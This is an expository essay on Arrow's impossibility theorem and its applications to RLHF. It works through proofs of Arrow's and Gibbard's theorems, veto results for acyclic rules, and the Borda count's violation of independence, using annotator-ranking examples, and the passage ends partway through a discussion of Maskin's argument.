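# Which of Arrow's axioms to give up when aggregating preferences for AI

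## What did Arrow prove, and where does his theorem meet AI training?

Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1950. It is a result in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. Arrow considered procedures that take any collection of individual rankings and return one ranking for the group, and he set out several conditions that such a procedure should meet. He proved that no procedure can meet all of them when there are three or more options.

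For decades the theorem mattered mainly in the study of elections and welfare economics. It now also bears on AI, because chatbot developers collect many people's judgments about which answers are better and train one model on all of them. The people disagree, so the training procedure has to settle their disagreements, and any procedure the developers pick violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. The two serious candidates to give up are the condition that the group's comparison of two options does not depend on any other option, and the condition that the group's comparisons form a consistent ranking of all the options.

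### Three people and three responses

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a landlord is refusing to return a deposit and asks what to do. The model could draft a firm letter (response A), explain the tenant's rights (response B), or ask some questions about the lease first (response C). Three people rank the responses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | B | C |
| Emil | B | C | A |
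| Farah | C | A | B |

Each response here is an *alternative*, and a *profile* consists of one ranking from each person. An aggregation rule takes a profile and produces a *social preference*, the group's comparison of the alternatives. The notation x R y means that the social preference puts x at least as high as y. If x R y holds and y R x does not, the social preference for x is strict, written x P y; if both hold, the group is indifferent. A social preference is *complete* if x R y or y R x, or both, holds for every pair of alternatives x and y. It is *transitive* if x R y and y R z imply x R z. A relation with both properties is a ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow assumed that each individual's preferences have this form.

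Majority voting on each pair, which looks like the obvious rule, can rank responses in a circle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Dana and Farah prefer A to B, Dana and Emil prefer B to C, and Emil and Farah prefer C to A, so each majority is two to one. Whichever response the developer picks, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. The circle is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

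### The conditions and the theorem

Condorcet and his successors mostly examined particular voting procedures and catalogued their faults. Arrow went the other way and began with the properties. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five, for a rule f that n people apply to a fixed set of alternatives:

- Unrestricted domain: f returns a result for every list R₁, …, Rₙ of individual rankings. No combination of opinions is off limits. Three alternatives allow 13 rankings, counting those with ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles and the rule must cope with each.
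- Social ordering: the social preference is complete and transitive at every profile.
- Pareto: if every person strictly prefers x to y, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if each person compares x and y the same way in two profiles, then f also compares x and y the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preference for any x over any y guarantees x P y at every profile.

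IIA is the hardest condition to interpret. Suppose Dana's ranking had been BAC, Emil's CAB and Farah's BCA. Dana would still prefer A to C, and the other two would still prefer C to A. Only B's position would have changed, so IIA requires the social comparison of A and C to stay the same. The condition links what a rule does at one profile to what it does at another, with the alternatives held fixed. Removing an option from the list is a different matter, although Arrow himself blurred the distinction by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close. IIA also allows things other than preferences to count. A rule can satisfy it and still treat a pair containing a dangerous response differently from other pairs, as long as it treats that pair by the same standard at every profile.

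Arrow's theorem: with three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Any four of the axioms can hold together. Majority voting fails only social ordering. Always copying Dana's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. The Borda count, which gives alternatives points for their position in each ranking, fails only IIA, and a rule that always returns alphabetical order fails only Pareto. A cycle needs at least three alternatives, so with only two, majority voting satisfies every axiom.

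### Why the conditions force a dictator

A common proof uses decisive groups. A group is *decisive* for x over y if the social preference puts x above y whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers. Pareto makes the group of all n people decisive on every pair. The rest of the argument shrinks that group, and *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) presents it in two lemmas, field expansion and group contraction.

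Field expansion shows that power over one pair is power over every pair. Suppose a group G prevails on A over B even when everyone outside G prefers B to A. Take a profile in which G's members rank the responses A, B, C, while the outsiders put B above both A and C and compare A with C however they like. Then:

1. A is socially above B, because G prevails on that pair.
2. B is socially above C, by Pareto, because everyone has it so.
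3. A is therefore socially above C, by transitivity.

The set-up allows the outsiders to rank A and C in any way. By IIA, society therefore prefers A to C in every profile where G's members do, wherever B is ranked, so G is decisive for A over C. The same argument with the letters exchanged covers the other ordered pairs.

Group contraction shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose G is such a group, and split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Let G₁ rank the responses ABC, G₂ rank them BCA, and everyone outside G rank them CAB. (This is Condorcet's cycle again, with blocs in place of Dana, Emil and Farah.) All of G prefers B to C, so B is socially above C. If A is socially above C, then G₁ has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers C to A. Otherwise C is at least as high as A, so B is above A by transitivity, and G₂ has prevailed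 alone, since everyone else prefers A to B. In either case, one part has prevailed alone on one pair, so by field expansion it is decisive on every pair.

Three people need at most two rounds of this. A million annotators might need many more, but each round removes someone, and the process can stop only when one person is left, who is a dictator.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by showing that the overlap of two decisive groups is itself decisive. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2025) stays closer to Condorcet, giving a simple procedure that finds, for any non-dictatorial rule, a profile that leads to a contradiction. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends that link to rankings with ties. The cycle in majority voting is therefore one example of a wider problem. Any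 rule that compares pairs in isolation and responds to more than one person's preferences will fail on some profile.

The proof also shows how giving up IIA or full transitivity could avoid a dictator. Both lemmas use IIA to infer from a group's win at one profile that it can always win, so without IIA a group can win at one profile and lose at another. Field expansion needs transitivity only for strict preferences. Group contraction needs more, because it combines "B above C" with "C at least as high as A", and society may be indifferent between C and A. If social indifference need not be transitive, the contraction can stop before it reaches one person, but it then leaves an oligarchy, a small group whose members can each block a decision.

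### Where the social ranking sits in RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. First, annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Second, developers fit a *reward model*, typically a neural network, that assigns each response a score, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is y's score minus y′'s. A gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 to about 88 per cent. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the *policy*, so that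 its responses score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The reward model serves as the social ranking. Its scores rank all responses to a given prompt, and because the scores are numbers, the ranking is complete and transitive whatever the annotators said. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore classes a reward model fitted to several annotators' comparisons as a preference aggregation rule. Strictly, the fitting procedure is the rule and the fitted scores are its output.

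Because a reward model gives each response a score, it always produces a social ordering. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can represent cyclic majority preferences. In the deposit example, each of the three majorities is two to one, so a faithful model would predict 67 per cent for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, but no three scores can produce those predictions. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. A reader who saw only the scores could not distinguish the cycle from general indifference.

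Practitioners do not usually think of this as voting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable if annotators share a standard and only make occasional mistakes, in which case Arrow's problem hardly arises. But if they want different things, the method determines whose preferences prevail.

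Arrow's setting differs from AI training in some ways. Annotators label a few pairs of responses instead of ranking them all, there are too many possible responses to list, and users interact with the policy, not the reward model. Halpern and colleagues warn that a policy may lack the good aggregation properties of the reward model used to train it. But the theorem still applies when data is sparse. A rule that uses only part of each person's ranking is still a function of the full rankings, so the theorem covers it, setting aside randomness in which labels are collected. And if no rule meets the conditions for three fixed responses to one prompt, none will meet them across millions of prompts.

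### Mishra's application of the theorem

Abhilash Mishra of the University of Chicago was the first to spell this out at length for RLHF, in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). In his setup, the alternatives are whole sequences of prompts and answers, and the voters are the human "reinforcers" who judge them. Earlier critics had complained that these people do not resemble the product's users. Mishra assumed, for the sake of argument, that the group was perfectly representative, and concluded that even then no democratic procedure could align one model with everybody.

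In Mishra's example, 30 per cent of reinforcers rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if only first places count, but output 1 wins by 55 to 45 if output 3 is eliminated and its supporters are transferred to their second choice. (Mishra's text swaps the names of these two voting rules.) The rankings also form a Condorcet cycle, because 55 per cent prefer 1 to 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1.

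Mishra concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule exists for training AI systems while treating every annotator equally. Two companies with similar annotators could end up with differently aligned models because they aggregate preferences differently, so he recommended that developers disclose their voting rules, for instance in a release's model card. He also drew on Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule that handles all possible preferences can both respect unanimity and give each of two people the final say over some private matter. Mishra argued from this that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible and that developers should build models for particular groups of users.

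Mishra's recommendation to disclose is sounder than the reasoning behind it. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all the conditions, not that democratic rules fail to be unique, and many rules are available once a designer relaxes one condition. The theorem also allows equal treatment. The Borda count gives every annotator the same weight, though it violates IIA. Mishra's example for Sen's theorem is also wrong. One reinforcer ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both put 3 above 1, and if the second person's right settles 2 above 3, the result is the consistent order 2, 3, 1. To get Sen's contradiction, the second person must rank them 1, 2, 3. Then the first person's right puts 3 above 1, the second person's right puts 2 above 3, and both agree that 1 beats 2.

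The basic observation has still lasted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Mishra in explaining that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

### Why Pareto and non-dictatorship stay

Arrow thought the Pareto condition was "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Philosophers have since debated it, mainly because of the conflict Sen identified between it and private rights. For a chatbot, though, the condition only requires that a response every annotator finds worse not score higher. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a baseline that every standard voting rule meets.

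Giving up Pareto would gain very little anyway. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, recall a result by Murakami and Wilson, who replaced Pareto with a weaker requirement that for any x and y, the rule ranks x strictly above y in at least one profile. With the other conditions in place, the rule must then have either a dictator or an *inverse dictator*, a person such that the social ranking reverses all of their strict preferences. If even that requirement is dropped, the alternatives divide into blocks whose order is fixed in advance. Within each block, the rule either imposes a tie or has a dictator or inverse dictator.

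Non-dictatorship requires so little that there is hardly any room to weaken it. Mishra notes in a footnote that a training process in which two annotators held all the power would satisfy it, though nobody would call that process democratic. The word "dictator" can mislead when the range of possible opinions is narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee member who leads no one but counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, because he always adopts the view of whoever sits nearest and so always ends up in the majority. But with an unrestricted domain, there are profiles in which everybody else disagrees with the dictator and the dictator still wins. An assistant built for one customer can follow that customer's ranking, but that involves no aggregation.

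### What other information would buy

Two further ways out change what goes into the rule. One is to collect more than rankings. If Dana's dislike of C and Farah's liking for it could be measured on the same scale, a developer could add them up. Sen showed that precise numbers for each person are not enough unless they are also comparable between people. Grades such as "good" and "poor" can also work, without any arithmetic, because ranking responses by their median grade satisfies suitably restated versions of Arrow's conditions. But this requires annotators to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their thresholds can differ freely, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

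Ordinary RLHF data contains no such common scale. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in which response gives them more total welfare. With one comparison from each person, an indifferent public looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong preferences.

The other way is to give up unrestricted domain and assume that people's disagreements have a structure, so the rule need not handle every profile. Suppose the responses to a prompt lie on a line from blunt to cautious, and everyone likes a response less the further it lies from their own favourite point. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such people, majority voting always yields a ranking, headed by the median person's favourite. Dana, Emil and Farah do not fit on any such line, because the middle of three alternatives can never be anyone's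 last choice, and each of their three responses is someone's last choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a different structure, linear social choice, in which preferences depend linearly on known features of a response.

Such assumptions may hold for some prompts. But a general-purpose chatbot has to answer questions about recipes, divorce and religion, and no single line or list of features is likely to organise people's disagreements about all three. The model has to do something with each prompt, even when people's preferences don't fit the assumptions. Holliday and Kelley make the corresponding point about elections, where a constitution cannot throw out all the ballots whenever they fail a mathematical test.

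When the developer has only rankings, and those rankings may take any form, unrestricted domain stays in force along with Pareto and non-dictatorship. That leaves IIA and full transitivity as the axioms to weaken. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the lesson of most of the literature is that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes requires weakening IIA. Holliday and Kelley would weaken both axioms, which keeps more of what made IIA attractive. The case against relaxing transitivity alone depends on how much power the resulting oligarchs would have.

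## What happens if only strict preference must be transitive?

Arrow's social ordering condition requires social indifference to be transitive, as well as strict preference. If society is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, it must also be indifferent between x and z. But suppose a chatbot writes a hundred versions of a letter, each one word longer than the last. A reader could reasonably be indifferent between each version and the next, and still prefer the first to the hundredth. In 1969 the philosopher Frederic Schick proposed resolving Arrow's problem by dropping the requirement that social indifference be transitive.

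The weaker requirement, called *quasi-transitivity*, is that if society strictly prefers x to y and y to z, then it strictly prefers x to z. Social indifference need not be transitive. The social preference must still be complete, and individuals still have fully transitive rankings.

### The Pareto extension rule

Amartya Sen showed that requiring only strict preference to be transitive is enough to avoid a dictator. His example, the *Pareto extension rule*, places x strictly above y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. Two options tie if the rule places neither above the other.

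*Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) illustrates the rule with a profile of three people. In the deposit example, this corresponds to Dana ranking the responses ABC, Emil BAC and Farah ACB. All three prefer A to C, so A is socially above C. Emil disagrees with the others about A and B, and Farah disagrees with the others about B and C, so each of those pairs ties. Under full transitivity, the two ties would imply that A and C also tie, although everybody prefers A.

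Strict preference under the rule is transitive. If the rule ranks A above B and B above C, then nobody prefers B to A or C to B, so nobody prefers C to A. Somebody strictly prefers A to B, and since that person ranks B at least as high as C, they strictly prefer A to C. The rule therefore ranks A above C.

The rule also meets Arrow's other conditions. It gives a complete social preference at every profile and respects unanimity. It satisfies IIA because it compares two responses using only people's preferences between those two. It has no dictator because one objection turns anybody's strict preference into a social tie.

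Sen went on to prove that the Pareto extension rule is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, IIA, anonymity and a stronger Pareto condition while producing a complete, quasi-transitive social preference. *Anonymity* requires equal treatment, meaning that the social preference stays the same if people swap rankings with each other. Under the stronger Pareto condition, x beats y whenever someone prefers x and nobody prefers y, and the two tie when everyone is indifferent between them.

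The rule is very indecisive. In the Condorcet cycle, where Dana ranks the responses ABC, Emil BCA and Farah CAB, they disagree about every pair, so all three responses tie. A response that is anyone's sole favourite can never lose, because that person objects to ranking anything above it. If 100 annotators have 100 different favourites, the rule eliminates none of those 100 responses.

### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

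Allan Gibbard showed that every rule of this type concentrates power in a group whose members each have a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, the result first appeared in a term paper he wrote as a student for a seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen taught at Harvard in 1968–69. Weymark's *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper* (2014) dates the paper to December 1968 or January 1969. It was first published as Gibbard's *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), which also questions whether society needs one fixed ranking at all. A second paper from 1969–70, Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), replies to Schick.

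Because of this delay, recent papers often date the theorem to 2014, decades after the work that built on it. Authors also sometimes treat the two results as one. Sen showed that rules without a dictator exist once social indifference can be intransitive, and Gibbard showed that all of these rules are oligarchies.

Gibbard's theorem applies when there are three or more alternatives and finitely many people. If a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and IIA and always produces a complete, quasi-transitive social preference, then there is exactly one *oligarchy*. This is a group such that society strictly prefers x to y whenever all its members do, whatever anyone else thinks, and is indifferent between x and y whenever two of its members have opposite strict preferences about them.

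A dictator is an oligarchy of one, so non-dictatorship only guarantees that the oligarchy has at least two members.

### Proof of the theorem

Field expansion, the first lemma in the proof of Arrow's theorem, showed that a group is decisive on every pair if it prevails on one pair when everyone else opposes it. The lemma combines only strict preferences, so it still holds when only strict preference must be transitive. *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* (Piggins 2017) derives Gibbard's theorem from field expansion, without using the second lemma, group contraction.

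Begin with any two decisive groups, G and H, and consider this profile:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in both G and H | A | C | B |
| People in G only | B | A | C |
| People in H only | C | B | A |
| Everyone else | B | A | C |

Everyone in G prefers A to C, so A is socially above C. Everyone in H prefers C to B, so C is socially above B. By quasi-transitivity, A is socially above B. Only the people in both groups prefer A to B, and their preference has prevailed over everyone else's, so by field expansion they are decisive on every pair. The two groups must have at least one member in common, since otherwise everyone would prefer B to A and, by Pareto, B would be socially above A.

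The overlap of any two decisive groups is therefore decisive. If there are finitely many people, so is the overlap of all the decisive groups, which we can call O. O is the smallest decisive group, because every decisive group contains it.

Each member of O has a veto. To see why, suppose Dana belongs to O but has no veto. Then there is a profile at which she prefers some response A to another response B and society strictly prefers B to A. Keep everyone's comparison of A and B as it is, but move C so that Dana ranks the responses A, C, B and everyone else puts C last. Then:

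1. B is still socially above A, by IIA.
2. A is socially above C, by Pareto, because everyone prefers A to C.
3. B is therefore socially above C, by quasi-transitivity.

Dana prefers C to B, and everyone else prefers B to C. Society ranks B above C, so by field expansion everyone other than Dana forms a decisive group. This is a contradiction, because every decisive group contains O, and O contains Dana.

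Suppose Dana prefers x to y and another member of O prefers y to x. Dana's veto stops society from strictly preferring y, and the other member's veto stops it from strictly preferring x. Since the social preference is complete, x and y tie.

Full transitivity would reduce O to one person. Suppose O consists of Dana, who ranks the responses ABC, and Emil, who ranks them BCA. Both prefer B to C, so B is socially above C. They disagree about A and B, and about A and C, so both pairs tie. If indifference were transitive, B and C would also tie, which contradicts society's strict preference for B over C. The same contradiction arises for any larger oligarchy if one member ranks the responses as Dana does and the rest as Emil does. Quasi-transitivity permits this outcome, in which A and B remain and Farah's favourite, C, is eliminated.

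Duddy and Piggins give another proof of the theorem, which also shows how to find the oligarchs. They start with everyone preferring x to y, then switch people one at a time until everyone prefers y to x. At some point a strict social preference for y appears, and the person whose switch produced it has a veto. Repeating this for every possible order of switching (six orders for three people) identifies the whole oligarchy. Under the Pareto extension rule, the last person to switch always produces the strict preference, and anyone can be last, so everyone has a veto.

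Mathematicians describe the same structure with *filters*. A filter is a family of groups that excludes the empty group, includes every group that contains one of its groups, and includes the overlap of any two of its groups. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves that a rule that uses one family of winning groups for all pairs is oligarchic exactly when that family is a filter. An *ultrafilter* is a filter that, for every group, includes either that group or its complement. *Computability of simple games* (2007) explains that filters produce transitive strict preferences, whereas ultrafilters produce the stronger consistency that Arrow demanded and, with finitely many people, a dictator. Arrow's requirement makes one side decisive however the population splits, but quasi-transitivity allows splits in which neither side is decisive.

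Only members of the smallest decisive group are sure to have vetoes. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) attributes a veto to every member of a decisive group, which is too broad. If Dana is a dictator, she and Emil together form a decisive group, but Emil cannot block anything.

### What it costs to give everyone a veto

Gibbard called the resulting system a *liberum veto oligarchy*, after the right of any single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. He thought it "a terrible way to govern a large group". A small oligarchy can ignore everybody else, while the members of a large one will rarely agree on anything.

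Anonymity settles how large the oligarchy must be. If Dana were an oligarch and Emil were not, exchanging their rankings would change the result at some profile, so everyone must be an oligarch. (Sen's characterisation then follows quickly. Any disagreement produces a tie, and the stronger Pareto condition settles the pairs on which nobody disagrees.)

To see how much this costs, suppose 100 people each independently prefer response x to response y with probability 0.95, and otherwise prefer y. Nearly everyone would call x the better response. But the chance that all 100 prefer it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the Pareto extension rule almost always declares a tie. A smaller oligarchy would reach a decision more often:

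| Oligarchs | People outside the oligarchy | Chance that x is above y | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95% | 0% |
| 3 | 97 | 86% | 14% |
| 10 | 90 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

For 100 people to have an even chance of all preferring x, each would have to prefer it with probability 0.993. For 1,000 people, each probability would have to be 0.9993.

Real annotators do not judge independently, so if y is gibberish, a thousand may well agree that x is better. But annotators make mistakes, and under this rule one careless click has the same effect as a considered objection. Holliday and Kelley accept that unanimity may suit some small committees that value and can achieve it, but they think individual vetoes are impractical wherever conflict is inevitable.

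The veto in Gibbard's theorem is too weak to let one alarmed annotator stop a dangerous response. If Dana, one of the oligarchs, thinks y is dangerous and prefers x, she can prevent society from ranking y above x, but she cannot get x ranked above y as long as another oligarch prefers y. The two responses tie, so the dangerous one stays available.

### Leaving pairs unranked

A social tie under the Pareto extension rule often looks more like a failure to compare than a judgment that the options are equally good. Suppose A and B tie because people disagree about which is better, and everyone agrees that correcting a spelling mistake in A improves it. If A and B were equally good, the corrected A should beat B. Usually it still ties with B, because the people who preferred B to the original A also prefer B to the corrected one.

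Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dealt with this by keeping full transitivity and giving up completeness, so that society can leave two alternatives unranked. The result is still an oligarchy, whose members prevail when they agree. When two of them have opposite strict preferences about a pair, society leaves it unranked. The counterpart of Sen's rule, called the *strong Pareto rule*, makes the same strict comparisons but leaves a pair unranked when people disagree about it. In Duddy and Piggins's example, A is still above C, and B is unranked against both. This satisfies transitivity, which applies only where society has made a comparison.

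Weymark also proved a general theorem that covers both versions. Given Arrow's other conditions, a quasi-transitive social preference always leads to an oligarchy, and any further requirement determines what happens when its members disagree:

| Added requirement | When two oligarchs disagree |
|---|---|
| None | No strict preference |
| Completeness | A tie |
| Full transitivity | No ranking of the pair |
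| Completeness and full transitivity | Cannot happen, because there is only one oligarch |

Duddy and Piggins consider Weymark's approach arguably more attractive than Sen's, because transitivity seems a more compelling requirement than completeness. Weymark's approach may well describe disagreement more accurately, but leaving A and B unranked is no more helpful than a tie to a developer who has to choose between them.

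Duddy and Piggins try to soften the veto by letting society prefer x to y to some degree between 0 and 1. Under their *proportional rule*, the degree is the share of people who prefer x to y, not counting anyone who is indifferent. One dissenter among 100 lowers the degree from 1 to 0.99 instead of causing a stalemate. The rule satisfies Pareto and IIA and treats everyone equally. Duddy and Piggins argue that a large oligarchy whose members have such weak vetoes need not be objectionable.

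Whether the proportional rule counts as transitive depends on how one defines transitivity for degrees of preference. A weak definition requires the degree for A over B plus the degree for B over C, minus 1, to be no more than the degree for A over C. In the Condorcet cycle the first two degrees are 2/3, so the degree for A over C must be at least 1/3, and it is exactly that. A stricter definition requires the degree for A over C to be at least the smaller of the other two. It would then have to be at least 2/3, so the rule fails. Duddy and Piggins prove that full vetoes return under the stricter definition. Even under the weaker definition, the proportional rule does not select a response in this example, because each of the three responses loses to another by the same degree.

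### Ruling out only circles

*Acyclicity* requires only that strict social preference never run in a circle. A can be above B, and B above C, while A and C tie. *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* (Blau and Deb, 1977) explains that this condition is of interest because it avoids the voting paradox and still permits a choice. When it holds, any finite set of alternatives contains at least one that no other beats.

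With only a few alternatives, a rule can avoid oligarchy if social preference only has to be acyclic. Suppose society strictly prefers one of three responses to another when more than two-thirds of people do, and is otherwise indifferent. Of 100 people, 40 rank the responses ABC, 30 rank them BCA and 30 rank them CAB. Seventy prefer A to B and 70 prefer B to C, so society has both preferences. Only 60 prefer C to A, so society is indifferent between those two, and A is the only response that no other beats. The rule satisfies Pareto and IIA and treats all people and all responses alike. Blocking a strict preference takes 34 of the 100 people, so no individual has a veto.

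The two-thirds threshold comes from a counting argument. A circle of three responses has three steps, and nobody with a strict ranking can agree with more than two. Average support per step is therefore at most two-thirds, so the steps cannot all exceed it. With m alternatives, a circle can have m steps and each person can agree with at most m − 1, so the threshold becomes (m − 1)/m. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1974 result by Ferejohn and Grether that any lower threshold that allows more strict preferences also allows circles.

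The threshold rises quickly. With 10,000 annotators who all have strict rankings, the figures are:

| Alternatives | Support needed | Annotators needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 66.7% | 3,334 |
| 10 | more than 90% | 1,000 |
| 100 | more than 99% | 100 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 1 |

Blau and Deb's vetoer theorem places a similar limit on every acyclic rule that satisfies IIA, neutrality and monotonicity. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats all alternatives alike, and *monotonicity* means that extra support for x over y never hurts x against y. As Holliday and Kelley state the theorem, however the people are divided into groups, at least one group has a veto when its members agree, provided there are no more groups than alternatives. If there are at least as many alternatives as people, each group can consist of one person, so at least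 one individual has a veto. If the rule is also anonymous, everyone has one.

For three people, the proof uses the Condorcet cycle. Suppose none of them has a veto. Then at some profile society overrides Emil on some pair. By monotonicity and neutrality, Dana and Farah can override him on any pair when they agree, and likewise any two of the three can override the third. In the cycle, Dana and Farah put A above B, Dana and Emil put B above C, and Emil and Farah put C above A. The social preference is then cyclic, which transitivity rules out, so at least one of the three must have a veto. For more people, the proof uses a longer cycle.

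Monotonicity is hard to object to, but a developer might well reject neutrality to demand more support for a response that gives medical advice than for one that recommends a film. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, drop both conditions and assume only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, IIA and Pareto. They show that when alternatives outnumber people, somebody can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of alternatives grows without limit, the share of all pairs that this person can veto approaches 100 per cent. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends the results of Blau and Deb and of Blair and Pollak to vetoes held by groups, without assuming that there are more alternatives than people.

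The veto theorems are closely related. Banks (1995), in *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, derives Blau and Deb's theorem from a more general result about any acyclic rule that satisfies IIA. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* proves a similar impossibility for social preferences that may be incomplete but cannot contain a cycle with a strict preference in it.

Someone with a veto under an acyclic rule has less power than an oligarch. Acyclic rules can work like the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution, but the five together cannot pass one without votes from other members. The decisive groups under an acyclic rule form a *prefilter* rather than a filter, which means that they still have members in common, but those members may not be decisive by themselves. This is better than oligarchy for people without a veto,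 because their support now matters. But one vetoer can still cause paralysis by turning a preference that everybody else shares into a tie.

### Does avoiding vetoes require weakening independence?

Conitzer and colleagues say that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoers requires weakening IIA. Whether they are right depends on how consistent the social preference has to be.

If strict social preference must be transitive, they are right. Gibbard's theorem covers complete social preferences, and Weymark's general theorem covers incomplete ones. Neither theorem requires neutrality, monotonicity or a large number of alternatives.

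If the social preference only has to be acyclic, the conclusion no longer follows. The two-thirds rule for three responses keeps IIA, and with four or more people it has no dictator, no oligarchy and no individual with a veto. If cycles are acceptable, majority voting also keeps IIA without giving anyone a veto.

For chatbots, much depends on what counts as an alternative. Conitzer and colleagues note that in most RLHF methods evaluators choose from a small, explicit set of responses to a prompt, but that all possible responses could also be treated as the alternatives. If the developer only needs to compare four sampled responses, a threshold just above 75 per cent prevents circular preferences, and it takes a quarter of the annotators to block a preference. But a trained model can produce far more than four responses, and the reward model has to score whatever it produces. Possible responses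 vastly outnumber annotators, so any acyclic rule that is neutral, monotonic and independent gives somebody a veto. Blair and Pollak's result suggests that dropping neutrality would help little.

So a developer who wants one consistent comparison of everything the model might produce, with no individual vetoes, has to weaken IIA. How much depends on whether the developer also requires full transitivity. Holliday and Kelley note that with full transitivity, impossibility results persist even if IIA forbids only outright reversals, where society strictly prefers x to y at one profile and y to x at another although nobody has changed how they rank the two. They show that a smaller weakening of IIA is enough if transitivity is also relaxed. The Borda count keeps full transitivity and permits outright reversals.

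## What does the Borda count gain by giving up independence?

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described his voting rule in 1781. Each person ranks all the alternatives, and an alternative earns one point for every other alternative that the person ranks below it. With three alternatives, first place earns two points, second place one, and last place none. The rule adds up everyone's points and ranks the alternatives by their totals. In the Condorcet cycle, each response comes first once, second once and last once, so all three score 3 and tie.

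The Borda count meets all of Arrow's conditions except IIA. Any collection of rankings produces scores, so the domain is unrestricted. Ranking the alternatives by score gives a complete and transitive social preference. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything y beats in each ranking, so it earns at least one more point than y from every person, and Pareto holds. Nobody is a dictator. If Dana puts x one place above y, and everyone else puts y first and x last, Dana gives x one more point than y, but each other person gives y at least two more points than x, so y ranks above x despite Dana's preference.

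Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives a second way to calculate an alternative's Borda score, which is to add up the votes it would get against each of the others. A developer therefore needs only the head-to-head totals, not the full rankings, which is why the Borda count comes up in discussions of RLHF.

### Why a reversal might be a merit

The economist Eric Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a simple example of how the rule violates IIA. Here it is with 100 people:

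| | 45 people | 55 people | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | x, z, y | y, x, z | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| Second profile | x, y, z | y, x, z | 145 | 155 | 0 |

In the second profile, the 45 people move z from second place to last. Nobody changes how they rank x against y, but the leader changes from x to y, which violates IIA.

Maskin thinks IIA should not rule this out. In the first profile, the 45 people rank x above z and z above y, which suggests that they see a substantial gap between x and y. The second profile lacks that evidence. So z can be relevant to the choice between x and y even if it has no chance of winning, because its position carries information about how strongly people prefer one to the other.

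To make this precise, Maskin imagines an outside observer who sees a person's ranking but not their utilities, the numbers that measure how much they value each alternative. He assumes that the observer's beliefs are *exchangeable*. This means that swapping the names x, y and z would leave the observer's probabilities for the three utilities unchanged. It follows that

E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is not between them ],

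where u is the person's utility and E is the observer's expected value.

Suppose the three utilities are 10, 6 and 0, without saying which belongs to which alternative. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is 10. If z is at the top, the gap is 6, and if z is at the bottom, it is 4. Exchangeability makes all the assignments equally likely. For any three levels, the two smaller gaps add up to the large one, so their average is half of it, and the left side is exactly twice the right side.

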